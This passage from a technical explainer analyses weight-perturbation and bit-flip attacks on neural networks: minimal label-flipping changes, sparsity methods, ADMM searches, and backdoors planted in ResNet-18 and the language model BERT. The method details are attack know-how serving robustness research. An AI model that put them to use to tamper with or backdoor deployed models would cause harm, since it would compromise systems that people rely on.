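| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566, flip | 0.043, no flip | 0.022, no flip |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654, flip | 0.126, no flip | 0.074, no flip |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264, flip | 0.130, no flip | 0.087, no flip |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195, flip | 0.110, flip | 0.090, no flip |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406, flip | 0.112, flip | 0.091, no flip |

No change smaller than the calculated minimum caused a flip. With λ = 1, the changes were 1.3 to 3.9 times the minimum. In layer 2, cross-entropy pushed the target logit 15 points ahead. With λ = 100, the two successful changes were only 6% or 7% above the minimum.

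A rough calculation explains why λ = 100 worked in layers 4 and 5 but not in the others. Let d be the calculated minimum for a layer, and assume that the gap closes at a steady rate as the change grows. At the tie, the target's probability is about one half, so cross-entropy falls by half a point for each point of the gap that closes. The penalty grows at a rate of 2λd. The search therefore gets past the tie only if

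$$\lambda < \frac{m}{4d^2}$$

The margins that Evans and Tanner report after each run imply an original margin of about 5.7. The limit on λ is then about 8 for layer 1, 36 for layer 2, 62 for layer 3, and 130 for layers 4 and 5. These limits agree with all fifteen results. A suitable λ can differ greatly between layers because halving the minimum change raises the limit fourfold. It therefore makes sense that Liao and colleagues give each layer its own coefficient.

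The test covers only one input and one network. Simple algebra rules out a smaller change to the last layer, so that result was certain in advance. The earlier layers are a more useful check, because a different set of logits might have allowed a smaller change there, but the search didn't find one.

### A lower bound for any change

Theorem 3.1 covers one layer at a time. Evans and Tanner's Theorem 4.1 covers changes to any number of layers, but gives only a lower bound. Any change δ that alters the label has to satisfy

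$$m \le 2^{(p-1)/p}\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_p$$

L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest distance the logits can move per unit of parameter change. L is multiplied by √2 for the l2 norm and by 1 for the l1 norm.

To change the label, the fall in the source logit and the rise in a rival's logit must add up to at least m. If the logits move by an l2 distance D, these two shifts add up to at most √2 × D. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves both points for transformed images, without assuming anything about the classifier. D is in turn at most L times the size of the parameter change.

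In the worked example, the smallest possible change meets the bound exactly. Under l2, L is the length of z, which is 4, so the change must have a norm of at least 4/(√2 × 4) = 0.707. Under l1, L is the largest activation, which is 3, so the minimum norm is 4/3 = 1.333.

For a hidden layer, the bound is usually lower than the true minimum. Evans and Tanner calculate L from the length of the activations entering the layer and the largest factor by which the later layers can stretch a vector, but a real change rarely lines up with the direction that these layers stretch most. An earlier bound, in *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), uses the absolute sizes of the later layers' weights to track the worst possible error through those layers. Evans and Tanner consider it far less precise because it assumes the worst case at each layer.

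### Spreading the change over several layers

Changing several layers together can reduce the total change needed. Suppose two weights in series, both equal to 1, multiply an input of 1, and the attacker wants to raise the output from 1 to 4. The attacker can either add 3 to one weight or add 1 to each, since 2 × 2 = 4. Changing both weights reduces the l2 norm of the change from 3 to 1.41 and the l1 norm from 3 to 2.

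Evans and Tanner prove in Theorem A.2 that access to more layers never raises the smallest possible total, because the attacker can leave the extra layers alone. They have no closed formula for this minimum. Goldberger and colleagues explain that the problem is hard because the unknown changes in different layers multiply each other. This makes the problem non-convex, so a search can settle on a change that is smaller than any similar change but not the smallest overall.

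Evans and Tanner experimented on a ten-layer network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer and no activation functions. They changed the label of one of its 1,000 training points and retrained the network with a squared l2 penalty on the distance from the original weights. When they allowed changes in layers 1 to k, the norm of the change fell as k increased. When they allowed changes in only one layer, the norm was largest in the first layer and dropped sharply in the second. It then rose gradually with depth before falling in the last layer. All the changes were larger than the lower bound for a single layer, and the bound followed a similar trend from layer to layer. They also ran the experiment on networks with ReLU and tanh activations.

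Refaeli and Katz found that changing two layers also helps under the l1 norm, at least in their toy network. An earlier neuron outputs only 0.01, which the next layer multiplies by 1,000 to produce the activation of 10. Removing that 0.01 requires a change of only 0.01 and closes most of the gap. One output weight then has to change by 2.1, so the total change is 2.11 instead of 2.21.

The saving was much smaller in their tests on a trained MNIST network, where they measured the l∞ norm. Over 2,000 searches with one input each, the average change was 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one. With two inputs per search, it was 0.0459 with two layers and 0.0464 with one. Smaller changes are probably possible, because the search considered only a grid of intermediate values and stopped after 1,000 seconds. Their single attempt to change three layers gave a change of 0.25, even with an hour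 to run. Changing more layers may allow a smaller change, but it also enlarges the search space, which makes that change harder to find.

### Testing the bound by pruning a network

Pruning sets a network's smallest weights to zero to save memory and computation. Evans and Tanner used it to test their lower bound on ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network that they had trained with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular signal. The full network labelled images with a white square in the corner normally, but after pruning it gave them the attacker's label. For one such image, the margin before pruning was 2.55. The bound rules out a change of label as long as √2 × L × ‖δ‖ stays below this margin.

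| Weights set to zero | √2 × L × ‖δ‖ | Margin after pruning | Label flipped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 | no |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 | no |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 | no |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 | no |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 | yes |

The bound first allows a flip at 11%, but the label changes only at 17%, when the bound is almost 29 times the margin. The bound is a safe limit for this image, but it poorly predicts when the label will flip. Pruning removes the smallest weights, which does not shift the weights in the direction that moves the logits most. Even in a network trained to change its answer after pruning, most of the change to the weights had little effect on this margin.

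Evans and Tanner describe the 11% threshold as provable under their assumptions, one of which is that their value of L, about 563, is correct. They estimated L by starting from the unpruned weights and finding the direction in which small parameter changes move the logits fastest. The estimate can be too low if the search stops early, and L may be larger away from those weights, since in a deep network the effect of one weight depends on the others. If their value is correct, the absence of flips below 11% follows from the theorem and adds no evidence for it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* makes the same point about tests of its own inequality.

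Another of Evans and Tanner's experiments shows how much the direction of the change matters. They split the last-layer weight matrix of a backdoored network into ten components and removed the weakest one. For an ordinary image, this lowered the margin of 19.24 by 4.34, and the label stayed the same. For an image with the backdoor signal, it lowered the margin of 8.21 by 16.74, so the label flipped. The parameter change and its norm were identical in both cases, but the second image's activations lined up much better with the removed component.

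They also applied both methods to Phi-2, a Microsoft language model. Its layers aren't invertible, so they replaced the exact inverse in Theorem 3.1 with a gradient-based linear approximation. The later layers needed smaller changes than the earlier ones. Evans and Tanner then estimated how far they could compress the model's matrices from their full 2,560 components before its outputs changed on the samples they tried. The approximation gave a limit of roughly 1,900 components, and the more cautious lower bound gave 2,100. They treat the first figure as a measure of sensitivity, not a guarantee, because a linear approximation is reliable only for changes small enough to leave the pattern of active neurons mostly intact.

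## Why does the change spread over so many parameters?

Changing one weight in the last layer can be enough to flip one input's label, as the worked l1 solution showed, but actual searches change far more parameters. Zhao and colleagues ran FSA on each fully connected layer of their MNIST network in turn, with no kept inputs, and counted the parameters that changed.

| Layer | Parameters | 1 image | 4 images | 16 images |
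|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fully connected | 205,000 | 14,016 (7%) | 40,649 (20%) | 120,597 (59%) |
| Second fully connected | 40,200 | 5,390 (13%) | 14,086 (35%) | 34,069 (85%) |
| Last | 2,010 | 222 (11%) | 682 (34%) | 1,755 (87%) |

The number of changed parameters depends on the search method as well as the network. A gradient step moves almost every weight that can affect the loss, and the usual penalties rarely return a weight to exactly its original value.

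### Every active weight has a gradient

For one input and one layer, *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) derives the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix as

$$\frac{\partial \text{loss}}{\partial W} = e\,z^{\top}$$

The gradient with respect to a weight matrix is the outer product of the derivatives e and the activations z from the backpropagation equations, so the entry in row i and column j is $e_i z_j$. A weight's gradient is zero only if $e_i$ or $z_j$ is exactly zero.

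In the earlier toy classifier, z was (2, 1, 0, 1) and the cross-entropy derivatives were 0.594, −0.674 and 0.080, so the gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.188 & 0.594 & 0 & 0.594\\ -1.348 & -0.674 & 0 & -0.674\\ 0.160 & 0.080 & 0 & 0.080\end{pmatrix}$$

Nine of the twelve weights change in the first step. With the hinge loss, only six would change, because only the target class and the highest-scoring other class have non-zero derivatives.

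ReLU networks have many such zeros. When a neuron outputs zero, the weights leaving it get no gradient. The weights entering it get none either, because ReLU's slope is zero there. For one input example, the number of parameters with a gradient is the number of neurons with a non-zero e times (the number of active inputs + 1), where the 1 counts the bias. In a LeakyReLU or sigmoid network, outputs are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every weight would move.

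Zhao and colleagues do not report how many neurons were active, but their one-image counts fit this rule. In the last layer, 222 parameters changed, which is 2 × (110 + 1) and would mean two classes and 110 active neurons out of 200. The previous layer should then have changes in 110 neurons, and its count of 5,390 is 110 × (48 + 1). That would mean 48 active neurons one layer further back, where the count of 14,016 is 48 × (291 + 1). If the counts were unrelated to these neuron numbers, 5,390 would be divisible by 110 and 14,016 by 48 only about once in 5,000 tries. FSA therefore probably changed every parameter that had a gradient, even though its count-minimising version has a step that resets small changes to zero.

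Zhao and colleagues attribute the low number of changed parameters in the last layer to its more direct influence on the output. Layer size seems a better explanation, because FSA changed a larger share of the parameters in the last layer than in the first fully connected layer, and nearly as large a share as in the second.

With more images, fewer weights remain unchanged, because a last-layer weight has zero gradient only if its input activation is zero for every image whose loss involves that weight's class. Sixteen images can easily involve all ten classes, and the 1,755 changed parameters average about 176 of the 201 in each row.

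### A squared penalty makes spreading cheap

Suppose an attacker needs to raise the target logit by r, and n weights in the target row each multiply an activation of 1. Under a squared l2 penalty, changing one weight by r costs r². Changing all n weights by r/n costs

$$n\left(\frac{r}{n}\right)^2=\frac{r^2}{n}$$

Under a squared l2 penalty, spreading a total change of r evenly over 100 weights reduces the penalty from r² to r²/100. Under an l1 penalty, the penalty is r either way, so spreading the change does not reduce it.

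If the activations differ, the l2 solution still changes every weight with a non-zero activation, even when that activation is small. The slope of δ² is 2δ, which is zero at δ = 0, so the first tiny change to a weight adds almost nothing to the penalty. The slope of |δ| is 1 for any positive change, so an l1 penalty grows at its full rate from the start. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (Theodoridis, Kopsinis and Slavakis, 2012) makes the same point about norms in general, that large entries dominate the l2 norm while small entries still count under l1.

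They also solve a regression problem exactly for both penalties, assuming perpendicular inputs of unit length. The squared penalty divides every coefficient by 1 + λ. The l1 penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2, and sets any coefficient with magnitude below λ/2 to zero. With λ = 1, coefficients of 3, 1 and 0.2 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1 under the squared penalty, but 2.5, 0.5 and 0 under the l1 penalty.

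Gradient descent with a squared penalty has the same effect. In the toy attack, the penalty removed a tenth of the existing change each iteration. Even if the loss gradient became zero, 0.003% of the change would remain after 100 iterations, and the weight would still count as changed.

The penalty only partly explains FSA's high counts, though. With five attacked images and 15 kept images, FSA changed 1,964 of the last layer's 2,010 parameters when minimising the l2 norm, and still changed 1,606 when minimising the number of changed parameters.

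### Why gradient descent misses the zeros of an l1 penalty

With an l1 penalty, the minimum changes few parameters, but plain gradient descent rarely reaches it exactly. The penalty on a parameter's change δ is proportional to |δ|, which has a corner at zero and so no single slope there. *Simpler Methods Work Better for L1 Penalized Logistic Models and Large Datasets* (Raff and Holt, 2026) explains that software that computes gradients automatically usually takes the slope to be 0 at that point. A parameter attack starts with δ = 0 everywhere, so the penalty has no effect on the first step, which moves every weight that has a nonzero loss gradient.

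After that, the penalty pushes each change towards zero by a fixed amount, the step size times λ. This usually moves the change past zero rather than exactly to it. *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient* (Langford, Li and Zhang, 2008) explains that a gradient update adds two floating-point numbers, which rarely sum to exactly zero.

The worked example with activations (3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0) and a margin of 4 shows the problem when the attack uses the hinge loss, a step size of 0.05 and λ = 2.6. With these values, the penalty pushes each change towards zero by 0.13 per step. The first step changes ten weights. In the target row, the loss raises the weight on the activation of 2 by 0.10 per step. After the first five steps, the total change to this weight is 0.10, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and −0.02 respectively. Because the change is now negative, the penalty pushes it upwards along with the loss,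 and the sixth step takes it to 0.21.

Ziyin and Wang (2022), in *spred*, tested gradient descent on an l1-penalised regression problem with a known exact solution. They tried plain gradient descent with four step sizes, and Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. None of these runs reached a sparse solution, one with many exact zeros.

### Soft thresholding

Soft thresholding handles the loss and the penalty separately. The search first takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss alone, giving a provisional change v. It then moves every entry of v towards zero by the step size η times λ, and stops at zero if the entry would cross it:

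$$v=\delta-\eta\,\nabla\text{loss},\qquad \delta_{\text{new}}=\operatorname{sgn}(v)\,\max(|v|-\eta\lambda,\ 0)$$

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives this as the step of the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA).

In the worked example, the first gradient step raises the target row's weight on the activation of 3 by 0.15, and soft thresholding reduces this increase to 0.02. The weight on the activation of 2 rises by only 0.10, which is below the threshold of 0.13, so soft thresholding removes the increase, as it does the changes to weights on smaller activations. Only the weights on the activation of 3 in the target and source rows keep changing. After 34 steps, each has changed by 0.68 and the label flips. The l1 norm of the change is 1.36, close to the smallest possible value of 1.333. The search changes two weights instead of one because, for the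 same l1 penalty, raising the target's weight helps flip the label as much as lowering the source's weight.

The number of changed parameters still depends on λ and on when the search stops. With λ = 1, the changes to the weights on the activation of 2 also remain after thresholding. The search reaches a tie after five steps, with four changed weights and an l1 norm of 1.5. An attacker who stops as soon as the label flips can therefore change more weights than the l1 minimum requires.

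Rounding small changes to zero after every step is a poor substitute for soft thresholding. Langford and colleagues point out that a weight starting at zero moves only slightly in one step, so rounding keeps resetting it to zero before it can grow. With soft thresholding, the weight can grow if its loss gradient is larger than λ.

Other methods also produce exact or nearly exact zeros. Raff and Holt keep a zero weight at zero unless its loss gradient exceeds the l1 penalty's strength. This suits an attack because every change starts at zero. The rule does not return a weight to zero once it has moved, so they also prune weights during the search. Ziyin and Wang write each parameter as a product uw and penalise κ(u² + w²), where κ is the penalty's strength. For a given product, this penalty is smallest when u and w have equal size, where it equals 2κ|uw|. The penalty is therefore smooth in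 u and w but has the same minima as an l1 penalty on the product. In their regression test, this method matched the exact solution at every level of sparsity.

*Neural Network Surgery* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used soft thresholding with an l1 penalty on the distance from the original weights to plant backdoors in trained networks. Without the penalty, fine-tuning changed all 11 million parameters of a ResNet-18. With λ = 0.1, soft thresholding changed only 303, and the backdoor worked on 93% of the images with the trigger, compared with 99% for ordinary fine-tuning.

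They had much less success with BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which they used to classify film reviews. With λ = 0.3, the backdoor worked 99% of the time, but the search still changed 45.1 million parameters. Raising λ to 0.4 reduced this to 22.2 million, but the backdoor's success rate fell to 11%. Another of their methods achieved a 100% success rate by changing 1,000 parameters, so the backdoor did not need millions of changes. The search probably did poorly because soft thresholding shrinks useful changes by the same amount as useless ones. A λ large enough to remove the useless changes may also prevent the backdoor from working.

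### More inputs mean more constraints

Some of the growth in the number of parameters FSA changes is unavoidable, because each additional input restricts which changes will work. For an attacked image in a ten-class network, the target logit must exceed the other nine. If the attacker edits only the last layer, this puts nine linear constraints on the change. An image whose label must stay the same also adds nine, because the logit for its original label must exceed the others.

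Finding the smallest l1 change under these constraints is a linear program. *On Representer Theorems and Convex Regularization* (2018) gives a standard result for linear programs with m equations and non-negative unknowns. If the set of best solutions is non-empty and bounded, it includes one with at most m non-zero entries. To put the attack in this form, the attacker splits each change into a positive and a negative part and adds a slack variable to each constraint to measure the gap between its two sides.

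A constraint that holds with strict inequality has a non-zero slack variable, which counts as one of the m non-zero entries. The number of changed parameters therefore never needs to exceed the number of active constraints, which are those that hold with equality.

| Attacked images | Constraints | Parameters changed by FSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 222 |
| 4 | 36 | 682 |
| 16 | 144 | 1,755 |

If all 16 images can reach their targets, changing 144 parameters is enough. FSA changed 12 times as many. The smallest possible number is probably well below 144, because the target logit would rarely tie with all nine other logits at once.

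Kept images often add no active constraints, because many of them have enough margin to absorb the change, but they can still cause a search to spread. For example, FSA changed 1,026 parameters with one attacked image and nine kept ones, although 90 would have been enough if a solution existed. Each class has 201 parameters, so these changes involved at least six classes. A kept image has no hinge gradient while it keeps its label. The likely explanation is that either some kept images lost their labels during the search, which gave gradients to further classes, or several classes were the attacked image's leading rival at different times.

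Another of Zhao and colleagues' results shows that the counts are not true minima. When they attacked one, two or four MNIST images, FSA tended to change fewer parameters as the total number of attacked and kept images rose from 200 to 1,000. They suggest that preserving more labels forces the modified network to stay closer to the original, so it needs fewer changes. But if the larger set includes the smaller one, any change that works for all 1,000 images also works for the 200, so the smallest possible count can't fall as the attacker adds kept images. FSA must therefore have missed a solution that changes fewer parameters in the runs with fewer images. One possible reason is that FSA divides its gradient by a number that grows with the number of images, so with more images, more changes may stay small enough for FSA to reset to zero.

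### A dense change can still have a simple structure

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. The gradient for one input is a single outer product, so its rank is at most 1, even if it has thousands of non-zero entries. *Backward Lens* (2024) proves that the gradient for n inputs has a rank of at most n. In that proof, each input is a token, or piece of text, in a language model's prompt, so a 50-token prompt can produce a gradient of rank 50.

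If the attacker edits only one layer, the same limit applies to the total change after any number of plain gradient steps. The activations entering that layer stay the same, so all the steps for one input add up to a single outer product. A squared l2 penalty only rescales the earlier steps. When there are kept inputs, Evans and Tanner show that the exact l2 solution is simpler still, with rank at most the number of altered inputs, because the logits of the kept inputs do not change.

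FSA's change to 14,016 parameters in the first fully connected layer could therefore be simple. If it has rank 1, 339 numbers describe it completely, 291 for the active inputs and 48 for the active neurons. But the attacker still has to overwrite all 14,016 parameters.

Reducing the number of changes can make the structure more complicated. For example, soft thresholding with a threshold of 1 gives

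$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has four non-zero entries and rank 1, while the second has three non-zero entries and rank 2.

Like the earlier edit to the target row, a rank-one change made for one input affects another input only to the extent that their activations overlap. ReLU activations are never negative, so the other input is unaffected only if the two share no active neurons. If two MNIST images each activate 110 of the 200 neurons entering the last layer, they share at least 20 active neurons, so a rank-one change made for one image also shifts the other's logits.

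## How do attackers reduce the number of changed parameters?

Soft thresholding can produce a sparse change, but the best-known parameter attacks of 2017 to 2021 used other methods. GDA deletes small changes after its search, and FSA deletes them during the search. Two later attacks choose which individual stored bits to flip instead of choosing new values for whole parameters.

### Trimming a finished change

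GDA first runs gradient descent on the parameters until the network gives the attacked input its target label. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the attacker then sets the smallest remaining parameter change to zero, checks that the attack still works, and repeats. The attacker has to stop when zeroing the next change would bring back the old label.

In the earlier worked example, with activations (3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0) and a margin of 4, deleting small changes can reduce the number of altered weights from ten to two. The smallest l2 change altered ten weights and produced a tie. Suppose the descent overshoots and ends with a change twice that size. The target row has then gained (0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0), the source row has lost the same amounts, and the target logit leads by 4. Deleting the six changes of 0.25 cuts the lead to 2.5, and deleting the two changes of 0.5 cuts it to 0.5.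 Deleting either of the two remaining changes would put the source class back in front.

This trimming depends on how far the descent overshoots. If the descent had stopped with the target only 0.08 ahead, deleting even the smallest change would have reduced the lead by more than that, and all ten changes would have stayed. A strong penalty on the norm therefore leaves less to trim than cross-entropy with a small λ.

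An attacker can reduce the number of changed parameters by repeating the search with fewer parameters free to change each time. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner evasion attack, does this with the pixels of an image. Its l0 attack first runs an l2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then uses the gradient at the result to find pixels that matter little, fixes them at their original values, and runs the l2 attack again on the rest. Each new run starts from the previous solution, which saves most of the computation because removing one pixel usually changes the solution only slightly.

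In the worked example, the same procedure would reduce the number of changed weights from ten to four, then two, then one. The smallest possible l2 norm of the change would rise from 0.707 to 0.784, 0.943 and 1.333, because the remaining weights would have to change more to make up for the deleted changes. The final single-weight change is the same as the earlier l1 solution.

GDA deletes the smallest parameter changes, which works well for one input and one layer. In that case, plain gradient descent changes the weights in each row in proportion to their activations, so the smallest change in a row also contributes least to the logit. With several layers, a tiny change to one weight can affect the output more than a large change to another, so the size of each change multiplied by its gradient is a better guide to which changes the attacker can delete.

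### Splitting the problem with ADMM

FSA tries to keep the count low throughout the search. Gradient descent can reduce the loss but not the count. The count is easy to handle by itself, because each parameter adds either 0 or 1 to it. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which dates from the 1970s, treats the two parts separately and then makes their answers agree. Zhao and colleagues give each part its own copy of the change, here δ for the loss and q for the size:

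$$\min_{\delta,\,q}\ D(q)+G(\theta+\delta)\qquad\text{subject to } q=\delta$$

D is the l0 count or the l2 norm, and G is the sum of the hinge losses on the attacked and kept inputs. A third vector, s, keeps a running total of the disagreement between the copies. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Choose the q that minimises $D(q)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert q-(\delta-s)\rVert_2^2$.
2. Choose the δ that minimises $G(\theta+\delta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert \delta-(q+s)\rVert_2^2$.
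3. Add q − δ to s.

The number ρ sets how heavily disagreement is penalised. Only the first step depends on which measure of size the attacker uses, so the same program can minimise either measure.

Write v for δ − s, the vector that q should stay close to. Under the l0 count, keeping an entry $v_i$ costs 1, and setting it to zero costs $\rho v_i^2/2$. Keeping it is worthwhile only if the second cost is larger:

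$$q_i=\begin{cases}v_i & \text{if } v_i^2>2/\rho\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under the l2 norm, the step multiplies the whole vector by one factor:

$$q=\max\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho\lVert v\rVert_2},\ 0\right)v$$

For v = (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and ρ = 8, the l0 step sets every entry of 0.5 or less to zero. The table also shows the soft-thresholding step that an l1 version would use, although FSA has no l1 version.

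| Measure of size | Result of the first step | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|
| l0 count | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| l1 norm | (0.775, 0.175, 0, 0) | 2 |
| l2 norm | (0.782, 0.261, 0.087, 0) | 3 |

Unlike soft thresholding, the l0 step leaves the surviving entry at its full size. The l2 step sets all entries to zero if the whole vector is shorter than 1/ρ, and otherwise keeps them all.

For the second step, Zhao and colleagues replace the loss by a linear approximation, which gives a formula that needs only one gradient per iteration:

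$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\frac{\rho\,(q+s)+\alpha R\,\delta-\nabla G}{\alpha R+\rho}$$

R is the number of attacked and kept images, and α limits the step size. The new δ is a weighted average of q + s and the old δ, minus a gradient step.

This formula may explain why FSA changes so many parameters even when it minimises the count. δ has few exact zeros until it agrees with q, so an attacker who stops earlier and writes δ into the network instead of q changes nearly every parameter that has a gradient. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether they count the changes in δ or in q.

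### Fewer changes or smaller ones

Zhao and colleagues compared the two versions in two more settings, again on the last layer of their MNIST network.

| Attacked images | Images in all | l0 version: count | l0 version: l2 norm | l2 version: count | l2 version: l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,026 | 863 | 1,431 | 393 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,208 | 804 | 1,432 | 344 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,606 | 498 | 1,964 | 226 |

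Using the l0 version instead of the l2 version reduced the number of changed parameters only a little and more than doubled the l2 norm. For one attacked image and ten images in all, the l0 version changed 28% fewer parameters, and its l2 norm was 2.2 times as large. In the other two settings, it changed only 16% and 18% fewer parameters, with norms 2.3 and 2.2 times as large.

FSA's norms, like its counts, do not seem to be the smallest possible. With five attacked images, adding ten more kept images lowered the l2 version's norm from 344 to 226, although extra kept images cannot lower the smallest possible norm. The norms are also very large. A norm of 393 over 1,431 parameters means a typical change of about 10 per parameter, while the weights of trained networks are usually well below 1.

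This is surprising for the l2 version. Each logit is a linear function of the last layer's parameters, so the hinge loss is convex and the search has no local minimum that isn't also the global one. With suitable settings and enough iterations, it should find the smallest change. The l0 version has no such guarantee because the l0 count is not convex. The measured trade-off therefore describes FSA as Zhao and colleagues ran it, and a better search might improve both sides of the trade-off.

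Before the search starts, an attacker can also choose which parameters to change. In *Optimized Parameter Search Approach for Weight Modification Attack Targeting Deep Learning Models*, Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2022) did this to attack a classifier of breast-tissue images. They grouped similar images into clusters and picked one cluster to attack. They used the gradient with respect to one layer's inputs to find which inputs mattered most for that cluster. They then selected the largest weights attached to those inputs, up to a fixed number, and changed each by a small amount ε in each of s steps.

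This limits both the number of changes and the size of each one, which cannot exceed s × ε. The attack cut accuracy on the chosen cluster from 100% to between 0% and 2.7%. In the last layer, the effect of changing a weight depends on the activation it multiplies, not on the weight's original value, so a large weight is not necessarily the most useful one to change.

### Changed parameters and flipped bits

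Zhao and colleagues count parameters, but memory faults flip bits, and one parameter takes up several of them. An 8-bit network stores each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127, usually in a format called two's complement. With bits $b_1$ to $b_8$, the weight is

$$w=\Delta\left(-128\,b_8+\sum_{i=1}^{7}2^{\,i-1}\,b_i\right)$$

where Δ is the layer's step size. The integer 5, for example, is 00000101. Flipping its first digit, the sign bit, gives 10000101, which is −123. Flipping its last digit gives 4.

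The number of bit flips is a poor measure of how far a weight has moved. Going from 5 to −123 takes one flip, but going from −1 to 0 takes eight, because −1 is 11111111 and 0 is 00000000. An attack that changes n 8-bit parameters therefore needs between n and 8n flips, or up to 32n if the parameters are 32-bit.

Storing weights in 8 bits also limits how far one bit flip can move a weight. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) set the step size Δ to the layer's largest weight divided by 127. Flipping the sign bit makes the largest change, 128 steps, which is 128/127 of the largest weight. In the worked example, if the largest weight in the last layer is 1, one flip can move a logit by at most about 3.02 through the activation of 3. Closing the gap of 4 therefore takes at least two flips, although an attacker who could set weights freely would need to change only one weight.

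A weight's current bits also limit how the attacker can change it. A positive weight has a sign bit of 0, so flipping that bit can only make the weight negative. To raise a positive weight, the attacker has to flip one of its other bits from 0 to 1, which adds at most 64 steps.

Floating-point formats have no such limit. They store a number as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds the digits. In BF16, a 16-bit format common for language models, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) point out in *TFL* that such a flip can even produce an infinite value and cause errors during the computation. Changes this large are of little use to an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, but they explain why researchers regard 8-bit networks as harder to attack.

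### Bits as binary variables

Bai and colleagues search directly for the bits to change, treating each stored bit as an unknown that can be 0 or 1. They consider only the bits in the last layer's rows for the source and target classes, so no other class's logit can change. In ResNet-18, each of these rows has 512 weights, so at 8 bits per weight the search covers 2 × 512 × 8 = 8,192 bits, out of roughly 88 million in the whole network.

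Write b for the original bits and $\hat b$ for the new ones. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\hat b}\ L_{\text{attack}}(\hat b)+\lambda L_{\text{keep}}(\hat b)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \hat b\in\{0,1\}^n,\quad \lVert \hat b-b\rVert_2^2\le k$$

The first loss is the pair of hinges described earlier, and the second is the cross-entropy on the kept inputs. The cap k limits the number of flips. Each bit changes by 0, 1 or −1, so the number of flips equals the squared l2 norm of the changes. The attacker can therefore limit the count with a smooth function that gradient descent can handle. For ordinary parameters, by contrast, the l0 count and the l2 norm favour very different changes.

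The difficulty moves to the requirement that every bit be exactly 0 or 1. With 8,192 bits, there are far too many combinations to try. During gradient descent, a bit can take a value such as 0.3, which no memory can store. Bai and colleagues solve this with a method called lp-box ADMM, which replaces the requirement with two others that a continuous search can handle:

- Every value lies between 0 and 1, so the vector lies inside a box.
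- The vector lies on a sphere around the centre of the box, with $\lVert \hat b-\tfrac12\rVert_2^2=n/4$.

Each value in the box is within ½ of the centre value, ½. The squared distances can therefore add up to n/4 only if every value is exactly ½ away, at 0 or 1. With two bits, the box is a square, and the circle meets it only at its four corners.

As in FSA, ADMM gives each requirement its own copy of the unknowns. In every iteration, the method moves one copy to the nearest point in the box and another to the nearest point on the sphere. It then takes five gradient steps on the bits and updates the running totals of the mismatch. In the two runs that Bai and colleagues plot, the loss first falls clearly and then rises slightly as the values settle at 0 or 1. They note that the method is not guaranteed to converge, because the gradient steps solve their part of the problem only approximately.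 Both runs still converged within the 2,000-iteration limit.

The cap lets an attacker decide in advance how many bits to flip, but it also affects the reported counts. Bai and colleagues started at k = 5 for ResNet networks and doubled the cap when an attack failed. On the 8-bit networks, the attacks flipped an average of 5.57 bits for CIFAR-10 and 7.37 for ImageNet. For VGG-16, a much wider network, they started at 50 on ImageNet, and the average was 69.89. They also started at 50 for an ImageNet ResNet-18 trained to resist bit flips, and the average was 51.11. The counts stay close to the starting caps, and the researchers never tried a smaller cap after an attack succeeded, so some of these attacks would probably have worked with fewer flips.

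*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to images that carry a backdoor trigger. The search adjusts the trigger and the bits together. On ImageNet, flipping an average of 3.4 bits made an 8-bit ResNet-18 classify 95.63% of triggered images as the target class. The trigger also contributes to the misclassification, so this count is not comparable with those for unmodified images.

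### Flipping one bit at a time

The targeted bit-flip attack (T-BFA) of Rakin and colleagues uses a greedy search, which makes the best available single flip and then looks for the next one. The search comes from their earlier *Bit Flip Attack* (2019), which aimed to ruin a network's accuracy instead of producing a chosen label. Each round of T-BFA has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to every bit.
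2. In each layer, find the bit with the largest gradient among those whose flip should lower the loss.
3. Flip each layer's candidate in turn, record the loss, and restore the bit.
4. Permanently flip the candidate that gave the lowest loss.

The gradient for a bit is the gradient for its weight multiplied by the value of the bit, which is $2^{i-1}\Delta$ for an ordinary bit and −128Δ for the sign bit. High bits in weights with large gradients therefore rank higher. In the worked example, suppose the target row has a positive weight on the activation of 3 and a negative weight on the activation of 2, and the attacker wants to raise both weights. Flipping the sign bit of the positive weight would lower it, so the best available flip raises it by at most 64 steps, for a score of at most 64 × 3 = 192. Flipping the sign bit of the negative weight raises it by 128 steps, for a score of 128 × 2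 = 256, so this flip ranks higher even though the activation is smaller.

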